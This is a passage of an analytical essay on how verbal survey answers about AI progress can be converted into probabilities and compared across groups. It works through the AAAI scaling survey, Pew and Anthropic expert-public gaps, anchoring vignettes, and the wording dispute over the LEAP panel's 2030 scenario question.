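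Avalanche forecasting is an extreme case. In the Scottish research in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean a probability of 50% or less. One considered triggering an avalanche "likely" if it would happen on 8 slopes out of 100. Most slopes don't avalanche, so even 10% may seem high to a forecaster. The danger may also lower the threshold, since an 8% chance of death would make most skiers turn back. Because avalanches are both rare and deadly, we can't separate the effects of severity and base rate in this result.

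Wark found less evidence of context effects. When he put some of his expressions into sentences from intelligence reports, the most common interpretations stayed within 10 points of those for the expressions alone. But he used only one sentence for each expression, and none of the sentences described an event as unusual as the arrival of AGI.

AGI has no obvious base rate. A researcher who remembers decades of failed predictions about AI may start from a figure near zero and regard 15% as fairly likely. Another may start from AI companies' confident forecasts and answer "unlikely" at 45%, meaning less likely than the companies claim. The studies of single words therefore suggest plausible thresholds for the AAAI survey but can't establish the actual ones.

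### Converting the 76%

The combined figure gives an analyst one threshold, τ, the probability at which respondents switch from "unlikely" to the next answer up. If "unlikely" typically means 20% and the next answer means 50%, respondents might switch at around 35%. If AAAI offered no middle answer, they might switch at 50%.

Whatever τ is, 76% of respondents are below it if they all share it, so the median is below it too. Estimating how far below requires an assumption about how much respondents disagree. Suppose that their log odds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. On a normal curve, the point with 76% of people below it lies 0.71 standard deviations above the median, so:

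median log odds = ln(τ / (1 − τ)) − σ × Φ⁻¹(0.76)

With τ at 40% and σ at 1, the median log odds are −0.41 − 0.71, or about −1.11, which is a probability of 25%. About two-thirds of respondents would then have probabilities between 11% and 47%. If σ is 2, the median falls to 14%, and the same share would have probabilities between 2% and 55%.

| Threshold τ | Median if σ = 1 | Median if σ = 2 | Median if σ = 3.7 |
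|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 6% | 2% |
| 30% | 17% | 9% | 3% |
| 40% | 25% | 14% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 7% |

The last column uses the spread of answers in Adamczewski's pooled ESPAI data. The middle half of those answers put the probability of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%, which implies a σ of about 3.7 if the log odds are normally distributed. The AAAI respondents may disagree less, because the ESPAI forecast had a deadline and relied partly on fitted curves. But σ = 1 could easily be too low.

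The 76% is therefore compatible with a median of 33% or 2%, and the published result doesn't favor either. The calculation is still useful for checking the headlines, because a median of 25% would mean that the typical respondent thought scaling had a real chance of working, while a median of 2% would be much closer to "dead end".

The formula also assumes everyone has the same threshold. If the Illinois range of 10–30% covers the middle half of answers, the probabilities people assign to "unlikely" have a standard deviation of about 1 in log odds. Thresholds may vary about as much. If they do, and vary independently of people's beliefs, the analyst should replace σ with the combined spread of beliefs and thresholds. With an average threshold of 40% and a σ of 1 for beliefs, the combined spread is √(1 + 1), or 1.41, and the median falls from 25% to 20%.

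### What the separate shares would add

AAAI could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the shares for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" separately. An analyst would then have two thresholds and could estimate σ instead of guessing it, much as Carlson and Parkin did with inflation. If V is the share answering "very unlikely" and τ₁ and τ₂ are the lower and upper thresholds:

σ = [log odds of τ₂ − log odds of τ₁] / [Φ⁻¹(0.76) − Φ⁻¹(V)]

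Suppose people move from "very unlikely" to "unlikely" at 10% and stop answering "unlikely" at 40%. The log odds of these thresholds are −2.20 and −0.41, which are 1.79 apart. If 25% of respondents chose "very unlikely", the thresholds are 1.38 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation σ is 1.79 / 1.38, or 1.3 in log odds. The median is then 21%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other possible shares. Its last column uses lower thresholds of 5% and 20%.

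| Share answering "very unlikely" | σ, thresholds 10% and 40% | Median, thresholds 10% and 40% | Median, thresholds 5% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 26% | 13% |
| 25% | 1.3 | 21% | 10% |
| 40% | 1.9 | 15% | 7% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 10% | 5% |

When half of respondents choose "very unlikely", the median equals the lower threshold, whatever the shape of the distribution. The choice of thresholds would still matter, because the lower pair roughly halves every median in the table, and separate shares for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" can't show which pair is right. To settle that, AAAI would need to ask some respondents for a percentage as well, or print ranges beside the answer options.

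O'Donovan and colleagues would probably object to any such conversion. They argue that asking AI researchers for predictions hides the uncertainty and diversity of their views, and they contrast ESPAI with surveys in which scientists reflect on their own field, including AAAI's. But answering the scaling question also requires a prediction, and the combined 76% hides more of that diversity than a published spread of percentages would, because it groups a researcher who sees no chance with one who sees a 35% chance.

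### Which approaches, and what kind of intelligence?

Asking for percentages wouldn't help if respondents had different events in mind. "Current AI approaches" could mean only large language models, as Live Science assumed. It could also include systems trained to reason step by step, systems that use calculators and databases, and combinations of neural networks with formal logic. Researchers were already working on all of these when the AAAI report came out.

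Among those who answered the survey's reasoning questions, 61.8% thought symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and facts, would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. Someone with this view might doubt that larger language models will produce AGI but expect a system that combines them with symbolic methods to do so within ten years. The 76% figure therefore doesn't show that respondents thought AGI was far away.

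AGI is just as hard to define. Rossi, who chaired the panel, says in IBM's *Beyond big models* that "different people mean different things when they talk about AGI". Live Science describes it as a system that can learn at least as effectively as humans. One definition quoted by ELLIS Alicante's *AI researchers doubt current models will lead to achieving human intelligence* (2025) requires the same "competence and complexity as human intelligence", a much broader demand. Researchers don't agree on a test either. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that some saw a breakthrough when OpenAI's o3 model did far better on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, while others denied that the puzzles measured anything general.

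Suppose half of the respondents read the question as being about larger language models alone and had a median probability of 10%, while the other half included every method then in use and had a median of 37%. With τ at 40% and σ at 1 in each group, 96% of the first group and 55% of the second would answer "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The combined share is 76%, which the formula converts to a median of 25%. That matches neither group's median, and knowing the exact threshold wouldn't correct it.

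The same ambiguity makes it hard to check the respondents' skepticism against later events. AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures and now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October 2026 AIhub, where Smith had announced the AAAI report, ran an article titled *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever*. Researchers may well be more optimistic about scaling now, so the 76% is a poor guide to current opinion.

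But these advances don't settle whether the 76% were wrong. Developers have made models larger, but they have also changed the training methods and the tools models can use. Whether that counts as scaling up the approaches of early 2025 depends on how broadly one reads the phrase. A system that proves theorems may still fail a demanding definition of AGI, and there is no published deadline by which scaling had to succeed.

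A new survey could reduce the ambiguity by randomly asking half of the respondents about larger language models alone and the other half about all methods in use on a given date. Both versions would need the same deadline and the same description of what the system must be able to do. If the answers differed greatly, AAAI would know that much of the apparent disagreement about scaling came from the word "approaches".

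## Do experts and the public mean the same thing? The Pew and Anthropic surveys

AI experts work on AI for a living and most other people don't, so part of the widely reported gap between experts and the general public could come from the two groups using the same response scale differently.

The best-known study is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which compared 1,013 AI experts with 5,410 US adults from Pew's own panel. Pew recruited the experts, all living in the US, from authors and presenters at AI conferences. Because there is no census of AI experts, pollsters cannot weight a sample of them to match the population, as they can with US adults.

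The table combines figures from eWeek's *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Answer | Experts | US adults | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% | 36 |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% | 36 |
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% | 39 |
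| Positive about AI and jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| Positive about AI and the economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| Positive about AI and medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% | 25 |
| AI will lead to more jobs over 20 years | 19% | 5% | 14 |

The word "positive" can mean different things in answers about jobs. Since 73% of experts were positive about AI and jobs but only 19% expected more jobs, at least 54% were positive without expecting more jobs. They may have expected work to become easier or more productive. A member of the public who thinks first of layoffs could share all their predictions and still not answer "positive".

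### Equal beliefs, different answers

Suppose experts and the public have the same range of expectations about how much AI will raise living standards over twenty years, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that experts call any gain above 4% "positive", while the public, who give more weight to the disruption along the way, use the word only above 10%. Then 58% of experts and 16% of the public would answer "positive". Pew's figures were 56% and 17%, so a difference in thresholds could in principle produce the whole gap.

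The question about excitement and concern is harder to explain this way because it has a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited". If the public used that answer more freely than experts, a smaller share of the public would choose either side, but the two sides add up to 62% in both groups. For this explanation to work, both of the public's thresholds would have to be higher than the experts', by about the same amount.

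The probability approach shows how much higher the public's cutoffs would have to be if feelings about AI followed the same normal curve in both groups. On a scale of standard deviations from the mean, with excitement at the top, Pew's figures would require experts to answer "equally" between −1.04 and 0.08, and the public between 0.03 and 1.23. These ranges barely overlap, so nearly everyone who would answer "equally" by the experts' standard would answer "more concerned" by the public's. That is hard to believe, because the question asks people to compare two of their own feelings.

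A smaller difference in thresholds is more plausible. The next table shows how the public would have answered using the experts' thresholds.

| Assumed difference in thresholds | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| None (Pew's figures) | 51% | 11% |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 41% | 16% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 32% | 23% |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 41% |
| Experts' actual answers | 15% | 47% |

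A difference of half a standard deviation would account for a third of the gap in excitement and about half of the gap in concern. No one has measured the actual difference.

Some indirect evidence suggests that experts and the public don't differ very much in what they mean. Stanford HAI notes that both groups agree that AI will hurt elections and personal relationships. If the public generally needed much better news than experts before calling something "positive", they should look more pessimistic than experts on those subjects too. The job forecasts also have a fixed reference point, no change in the number of jobs. The public were more likely than experts to expect fewer jobs and less likely to expect more. A wider or narrower "not much difference" range can't explain that pattern.

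### When the spreads differ

Even if two groups share the same thresholds, their answers may not show which has the higher average. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) demonstrates this for surveys in which people call themselves "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". The argument applies equally to surveys of concern about AI.

Concern has no natural unit. An analyst can therefore relabel the latent scale, stretching some parts and squeezing others, without changing anyone's answer or anyone's place in the order. But relabeling does change averages. Suppose that people answer "not concerned" below 0, "somewhat" between 0 and 1, and "very" above 1. Group A has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and Group B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Now replace every value x with eˣ, which moves the thresholds to 1 and 2.7. The mean of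 a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ becomes:

new mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

| | Not / somewhat / very | Original mean | New mean | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12% / 67% / 21% | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Group B | 37% / 26% / 37% | 0.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

Group A is more concerned on the original scale, but Group B is far more concerned on the new one, because the new scale assigns larger numbers to strong feelings, which are common in Group B. The survey answers fit both scales equally well.

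With normal distributions, a reversal like this is always possible unless the two standard deviations are exactly equal. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, the analyst can reverse the order by stretching the bottom of the scale instead of the top. To rank the groups without assuming a particular distribution, the analyst would have to know that one group has at least as large a share of people above every possible level of concern. A question with three possible answers gives the shares above only two levels, so Bond and Lang consider the conditions for a secure ranking unlikely ever to hold. They reversed the standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research. They also tested the hypothesis that different groups translate happiness into answers in the same way, and consistently rejected it.

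One reply is to compare medians, as Le-Yu Chen, Ekaterina Oparina and colleagues recommended in 2022. Relabeling never changes who is in the middle, so Group A keeps the higher median in the example. Estimating where the median lies within a category still requires assuming a distribution, but the order of the groups' medians no longer depends on the choice of scale.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) answer in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that most reversals require people to use the scale very nonlinearly. The available evidence suggests that people use it roughly linearly. In 2008, for example, the economist Andrew Oswald compared people's ratings of how tall they were with their measured height and found a nearly linear relationship. Height is much easier to judge than happiness or the danger of AI, so this result is encouraging but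 not conclusive.

The gap between experts and the public in Pew's survey easily passes both tests. The median expert was "equally concerned and excited", while the median adult was "more concerned". Experts also chose the most concerned answer less often and the most excited answer more often, so their average is higher under any scoring that rises from concern to excitement.

Only a relabeling of the hidden scale could still reverse the order of the two groups. With common thresholds at −1 and 1, the Carlson–Parkin formulas give experts a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 1.80, and the public a mean of −1.04 and a standard deviation of 1.66. Because the standard deviations differ, an exponential relabeling can put the public ahead. But it would have to make a small change in feeling count about 13 million times as much at the lower threshold as at the upper one, which is implausible.

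### Rating the same imaginary person

Medians and linear scales don't help if experts and the public have different thresholds. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and three colleagues proposed measuring thresholds with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate themselves and then the people in the vignettes on the same scale. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in how they rate these people should reveal differences in thresholds. This is more direct than modeling thresholds from personal traits.

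King and colleagues tried this with a question about how much say people had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. Respondents in China reported more say than respondents in Mexico, where voters had recently removed a party that had governed for seven decades. When King and colleagues compared people's self-ratings with their ratings of the vignettes, the order reversed.

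A vignette about AI risk could read:

> Maria expects advanced AI to turn out well. But she thinks AI kills nearly everyone in 10 out of every 100 ways the rest of this century could go. How large a risk does Maria think AI poses to humanity: small, moderate, significant or almost certain?

Suppose a researcher calls both her own estimate of the risk and Maria's estimate of 10% "moderate", while a shopkeeper calls both his own and Maria's "significant". They use different words, but each puts their own estimate in the same category as Maria's. Someone who calls their own estimate "moderate" but Maria's "significant" must think the risk is below 10%. Further vignettes in which Maria's estimate is 1% or 50% would narrow the range.

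The method makes two assumptions. Response consistency means that each person uses the same thresholds to rate themselves as to rate the vignettes. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of whatever the scale measures, apart from random error.

Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions in 2011, using older people's ratings of their own physical and mental functioning in England. The researchers rejected both, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. Arthur van Soest and colleagues had more success the same year with students in Ireland. Vignettes brought the students' ratings of their own drinking closer to the amounts they reported drinking.

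Equivalence should be easier to achieve with the Maria vignette than with one about a person with a bad back, because Maria's states both the outcome and its chance. Still, people have given very different estimates of extinction risk when asked for percentages than when asked for odds, so "10 in 100" may not give everyone the same impression. Response consistency is the bigger worry, because people may judge a printed figure calmly but rate their own view by how anxious they feel. Experts may also find Maria's estimate alarmist and rate it higher than they would rate the same estimate of their own.

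### Agreement about conscious AI

Asking both groups for numbers avoids verbal thresholds. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) did this in May 2024, asking 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would first have subjective experience. It defined this as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. The researchers had published at leading AI venues, and 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. The adults came from Prolific, which pays people to answer online surveys, and matched the US population on sex, age, ethnicity and politics.

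Respondents saw either fixed dates or fixed probabilities. The table gives the median answers.

| | Researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that such AI already exists | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year for a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year for a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' median dates. The groups could still differ somewhat, since answers within each group varied enormously. If half of each group saw fixed dates, the survey could easily have missed a 5-point difference in the average probability for 2034, but not one as large as Pew's gaps.

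They also found no significant difference between the framings, unlike in ESPAI, but the raw answers look less consistent. A straight line between the medians for 2034 and 2100 reaches 50% around 2071 for researchers and 2078 for the public, compared with 2050 when the survey fixed the probabilities. As in ESPAI, people who saw fixed probabilities couldn't answer "never", which may have made their dates too early.

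Some differences between researchers and the public remained even when both gave numerical answers. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will never have subjective experience, while the median adult gave 25%. The averages were closer, at 29% and 37%, but still differed by far more than chance would explain.

The groups diverged more on policy questions, which they answered in words. For instance, 41% of the public but only 17% of researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 66% of the public but 41% of researchers supported immediate government regulation. These results don't show that answering in words caused the larger gap, because the policy questions also covered different matters, and two people who expect conscious AI in 2050 can still disagree about whether to ban it.

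Dreksler and colleagues also asked for one threshold directly, much as ifo did with its economists. They asked how confident people would have to be that an AI system had subjective experience before granting it at least some moral consideration. The two groups applied almost the same standard on this subject, with medians of 65% for researchers and 67% for the public.

### Expectations of a Nobel-level discovery

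The AI company Anthropic found a much larger gap when it asked about a defined capability with a deadline. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of responding Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes how Anthropic ran the surveys in August 2026. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults who had signed up for an online panel and weighted their answers to match the US population. Half of them answered about 2027 and half about 2030. Anthropic polled its own employees and did not weight the 1,334 replies. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used it.

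The public could also answer "don't know", while staff could only skip the question. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left them out. But even if 21% chose it on the question about a Nobel-level discovery, and all of them expected one, the public's figure would rise only to 52%.

A difference in thresholds would also have to be extreme. Suppose both groups hold the same probabilities, and staff answer yes once they think the capability is more likely than not. The public would then have to be 83% sure before answering yes if the log odds have a standard deviation of 1, or 96% sure if it is 2.

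People could still set different standards for "Nobel-level". An employee might count a useful new enzyme, while someone else expects a theory on the scale of relativity. But the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do on a list of eight tasks, from routine emails to Nobel-level discovery. Because both groups rated the same systems, today's AI works a little like a vignette. If they had very different standards for matching a skilled professional, they should have disagreed about the present too.

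Most of this gap therefore looks like a real difference in belief, but Anthropic's staff don't represent experts in general. They chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, and they may have used models that the public hasn't seen. The public's 39% also rose to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September.

Answers about people's own work need more care, even though they are numerical. Park reports that employed US adults expected AI to be able to do an average of 28% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic staff expected 75%. A programmer and a nurse can agree about what AI will be able to do and still give very different figures, because they have different jobs. To compare beliefs about AI, a pollster would have to ask both groups about the same job.

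Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this relationship was almost equally strong in both groups.

Anthropic also converted the answers into growth rates by putting each person's expectations about matters such as capability, adoption and time savings into its economic model. The median result for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. This conversion needs no verbal thresholds, but it depends heavily on the model. Someone who expects AI to do a quarter of her work may never have considered what that implies for growth, and might say 2% if asked. Anthropic could check for this by also asking some respondents for a growth rate.

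### Asking the public in other ways

The evidence on whether question format changes answers about excitement and concern comes only from surveys of the public. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random, and more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

The size of the difference varied widely. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 9% of adults were more excited than concerned, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 37% were equally both. In a March Quinnipiac poll that Roser includes, 34% expected AI to do more good and 55% more harm. If the two questions measured the same attitude, removing the middle answer would have moved about two-thirds of Pew's middle group to the positive side and hardly any to the negative side. But the questions may measure different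 attitudes, since a person can worry about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm.

Experts might also change their answers if they had to choose a side. If the 47% who were more excited stayed positive, the total positive share could be from 47% to about 85%, depending on how the middle group split. The gap between experts and the 34% of the public who expected more good could then be from 13 to 51 points. Experts would still be more positive than the public, but we can't take Pew's 36-point gap as the size of the disagreement.

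Pew could measure it better by randomly giving half of each group the current question and the other half a version without the middle answer. Adding a few vignettes to both versions would show how much of the remaining gap between the groups comes from differences in their thresholds.

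## Slow, moderate or rapid progress: the scenario question in the LEAP panel

Describing survey answers at length can help respondents interpret them the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2025 with three detailed scenarios for AI in 2030, which it called slow, moderate and rapid progress. But it asked people how many members of its expert panel would later choose each scenario, then reported the results as the chances of the scenarios themselves.

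### A panel that answers every month

The institute asked the scenario question in the first survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys. The 339 experts who answered at least one of them were 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute gives the same questions to 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and to about 1,400 members of the US public.

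Experts receive a new survey of five or six questions roughly every month and earn up to $2,000 a year. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 28% of the experts who replied but only 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave them less weight to correct for this, which hardly changed the results.

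Most LEAP questions ask for a figure that someone will eventually publish. For example, the median expert expected workers to use generative AI in 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Both groups forecast the same statistic, so the gap can't be merely a difference in how they use a word like "positive". Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly meant more AI progress. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of them and more in 21%. Superforecasters' and experts' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 69%.

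### Three descriptions of 2030

Respondents to the scenario question estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose, at the end of 2030, each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The scenarios described what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it. A capability counted only if AI could match the cost and reliability of a human professional in 2025.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a later survey that used very similar scenarios. The table draws on the paper's summary.

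| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs labs that rapidly improve solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Software | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Surpasses all freelance engineers |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |

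The average expert in LEAP predicted that 28% of panelists would choose "slow" and 23% "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate". The average member of the public predicted 26% for "rapid", although the public's expectations are generally lower than the experts'. People who have no idea how the panel will vote might give each scenario 33%, and a few such answers could raise the public's average for "rapid".

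### Two ways to get 23%

The November 2025 report said the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

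If every expert is 77% sure that no panelist will choose "rapid" in 2030 and 23% sure that all of them will, each expert's average prediction is 0.77 × 0 + 0.23 × 100 = 23%. Now suppose every expert is certain that exactly 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Every individual answer, and therefore the published average, is 23% in both cases, but in the second case the experts see no chance that the panel as a whole will call progress rapid.

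To convert a predicted share into a probability, an analyst needs to know how reliable the expert thinks the panel will be. Let *p* be the expert's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of panelists she expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share she expects to choose it if it doesn't. Then:

predicted share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

p = (predicted share − b) / (a − b)

The table applies this to a predicted share of 23%.

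| Choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Choose "rapid" if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% |

The two figures must agree only in the first row, the only one where the expert trusts the panel completely. LEAP didn't ask for *a* or *b*, so the 23% is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

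The conversion also assumes that respondents reported their average expectation. Bouchard argued that someone who is 51% sure of a 30% vote share and someone who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. That is natural if people report the outcome they think most likely. But LEAP scores these forecasts by squared error, which makes the average the best answer. An expert who gives "no votes" a 77% chance and "all votes" a 23% chance should therefore answer 23%, not zero. If LEAP scored absolute error instead, the best answer would be zero. Whether survey answers refer to a mean, a median or a most likely value is an old problem, and few respondents would have worked it out during the survey.

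Many respondents may not have noticed that the question asked them to predict votes. The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that it ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not remind them of this at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread it. Others could have been confused too, since the report itself had mixed up three quantities: the chance of rapid progress, the chance that panelists would choose "rapid", and the share who would choose it.

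### The correction and the case for asking about votes

By early December the institute had reworded the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". It had already agreed to make clear that the panelists would be choosing the best match among three scenarios, so a scenario could be chosen even if parts of its description didn't come true.

It also defended asking about votes. LEAP pays prizes for accurate forecasts, but in 2030 people may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so the panel's votes provide a result to score forecasts against. Forecasters call this intersubjective resolution because a group's judgment, rather than an outside record, settles the question.

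Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, gave a further reason. A stubborn panelist, Bob, might call progress rapid whatever happens, but he can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say. Asking for that prediction separates Bob's own view from the panel's. titotal replied that one question can't separate them properly. An expert who predicts that 50% will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is as likely as not and trust the panel to recognize it. Another may give the same answer because he thinks panelists will choose at random.

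Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which rested on several kinds of evidence. titotal accepted this, since the dispute concerned one question out of 18. But that question was one of the few about AI progress in general, so readers were especially likely to quote it.

titotal suggested asking for the probability of each scenario directly, then asking how the panel would vote. The first answer would show what experts believe, and the second could still earn a prize. If LEAP prefers to keep a single question, it could ask for a low and a high estimate of the vote share, as it does for many other quantities. With 10th and 90th percentiles, the experts who expect either no votes or all of them would answer 0% and 100%, while the experts who are certain of a 23% share would give 23% twice.

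Karger and colleagues did ask for probabilities in their own survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0% on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The figures for economists and the public are well below the vote shares that experts and the public had predicted in LEAP. This gap is to be expected if some panelists will choose "rapid" even when progress falls short of it. For example, a 14% chance of rapid progress gives a predicted share of 23% if 80% of panelists would choose "rapid" when progress was rapid and 14% would choose it when progress was slower.

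This comparison can't measure the effect of the wording, because the respondents were different and answered at different times. The new question was still partly indirect, since respondents had to judge which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match. But respondents had to give a probability, so readers can quote the 14% as one.

### Choosing the nearest bundle

Every scenario also bundles many achievements, a problem that asking for a probability doesn't solve. In 2030, AI might do research as the rapid scenario describes, write software as the moderate one describes, and still struggle to unload a dishwasher. Panelists would then have to decide which kind of progress matters most.

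A simple model shows how much can depend on this decision. Score AI's level in each area as 0 if it matches the slow scenario, 1 for moderate and 2 for rapid. A panelist gives each area a weight and chooses the scenario with the smallest distance:

distance = sum of [weight × (actual level − scenario's level)²]

If the weights add up to 1, this is the same as rounding the weighted average of the levels to the nearest whole number. The thresholds are therefore at averages of 0.5 and 1.5. In the example, research is at level 2, software at level 1 and robots at level 0.

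| Panelist | Weights for research, software and robots | Weighted average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory scientist | 70%, 20%, 10% | 1.6 | Rapid |
| Generalist | one third each | 1.0 | Moderate |
| Factory manager | 10%, 20%, 70% | 0.4 | Slow |

All three panelists agree on every fact about AI and use the same thresholds, yet each chooses a different scenario. A threshold for inflation is a single point on a scale, but here it is a boundary through a space with one dimension for each achievement in the scenarios, and the boundary's tilt depends on how each panelist weights those achievements. A Carlson–Parkin conversion would treat the three votes as disagreement about how much AI had progressed.

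The outer categories are also open-ended, like "higher" in an inflation survey. "Slow" covers everything from complete stagnation to nearly moderate progress, and "rapid" has no upper limit. Bouchard considered even the slow scenario wildly optimistic and put its chance at less than one in a thousand, partly because it includes household robots. Some respondents, according to one of the LEAP report's authors, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

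Bouchard worried that such an ambitious lowest option would also influence what respondents considered normal, and pointed to the institute's own finding that people give vastly different extinction risks when asked for percentages than when asked for odds. That finding shows that question design can greatly change answers, but not that it did so in LEAP. LEAP could test this by showing half of its respondents a version with a fourth scenario, in which AI hardly improves after 2025.

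### The voters of 2030

Respondents in 2025 had to predict both what AI would be able to do and how panelists would judge it five years later. The scenarios hold some standards fixed by comparing AI with professionals, salaries and prizewinning books of 2025, but they don't specify how much each ability should count. Once AI writes software better than any freelancer, panelists may take that for granted and pay more attention to whatever it still does badly. The 2030 panel could then call progress "moderate" that the 2025 panel would have called "rapid".

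The panel's membership will change too, which can shift the share of experts choosing "rapid" even if no one changes their mind. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, but by only 4% after that. If half of the panelists have lenient standards, and 50% of them would choose "rapid" compared with 10% of the strict ones, the total is 30%. If the lenient group shrinks to a third of the panel, the total falls to 23%.

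Panelists might also be tempted to vote for the scenario they predicted would be popular, since prizes depend on the result. But one vote among hundreds makes little difference, and Murphy and colleagues plan to reward honest answers when they ask the panel to settle questions.

### Comparing the scenarios with dates

The Forecasting Research Institute used a clearer version of the same approach in its June 2026 results. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The outcome still depends on the panel's judgment, but a majority either agrees or doesn't, so an answer of 80% can only be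 a probability.

The median expert answered 80% and, assuming it happens, gave a middle date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also answered 80%, with a middle date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a rough overall probability of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On these figures, AGI becomes more likely than not only around 2058. (This treats the separate medians as one person's answers, which is only approximately right.)

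The 23% for "rapid" would be hard to reconcile with these dates if it were a probability. Experts would be giving rapid progress by 2030 a slightly better chance than AGI by 2039, even though the rapid scenario includes robots that can work in any home and the AGI definition leaves out physical work. The conflict mostly disappears if the 23% is a minority of votes. A panelist can also choose "rapid" as the nearest match before AI meets the whole description. Finally, the 23% is a mean, which a few experts with very early dates can raise, while the AGI figures are medians.

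The comparison is closer for software, where AI in the slow scenario can do half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. The same 2026 survey asked when AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks on a benchmark from METR, an AI testing group. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Experts therefore expected software to be somewhat beyond the slow scenario by 2030, which fits their prediction that most panelists would choose "moderate" or "rapid". They may have been too cautious, since AI outpaced most panelists' near-term forecasts on another hard programming test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

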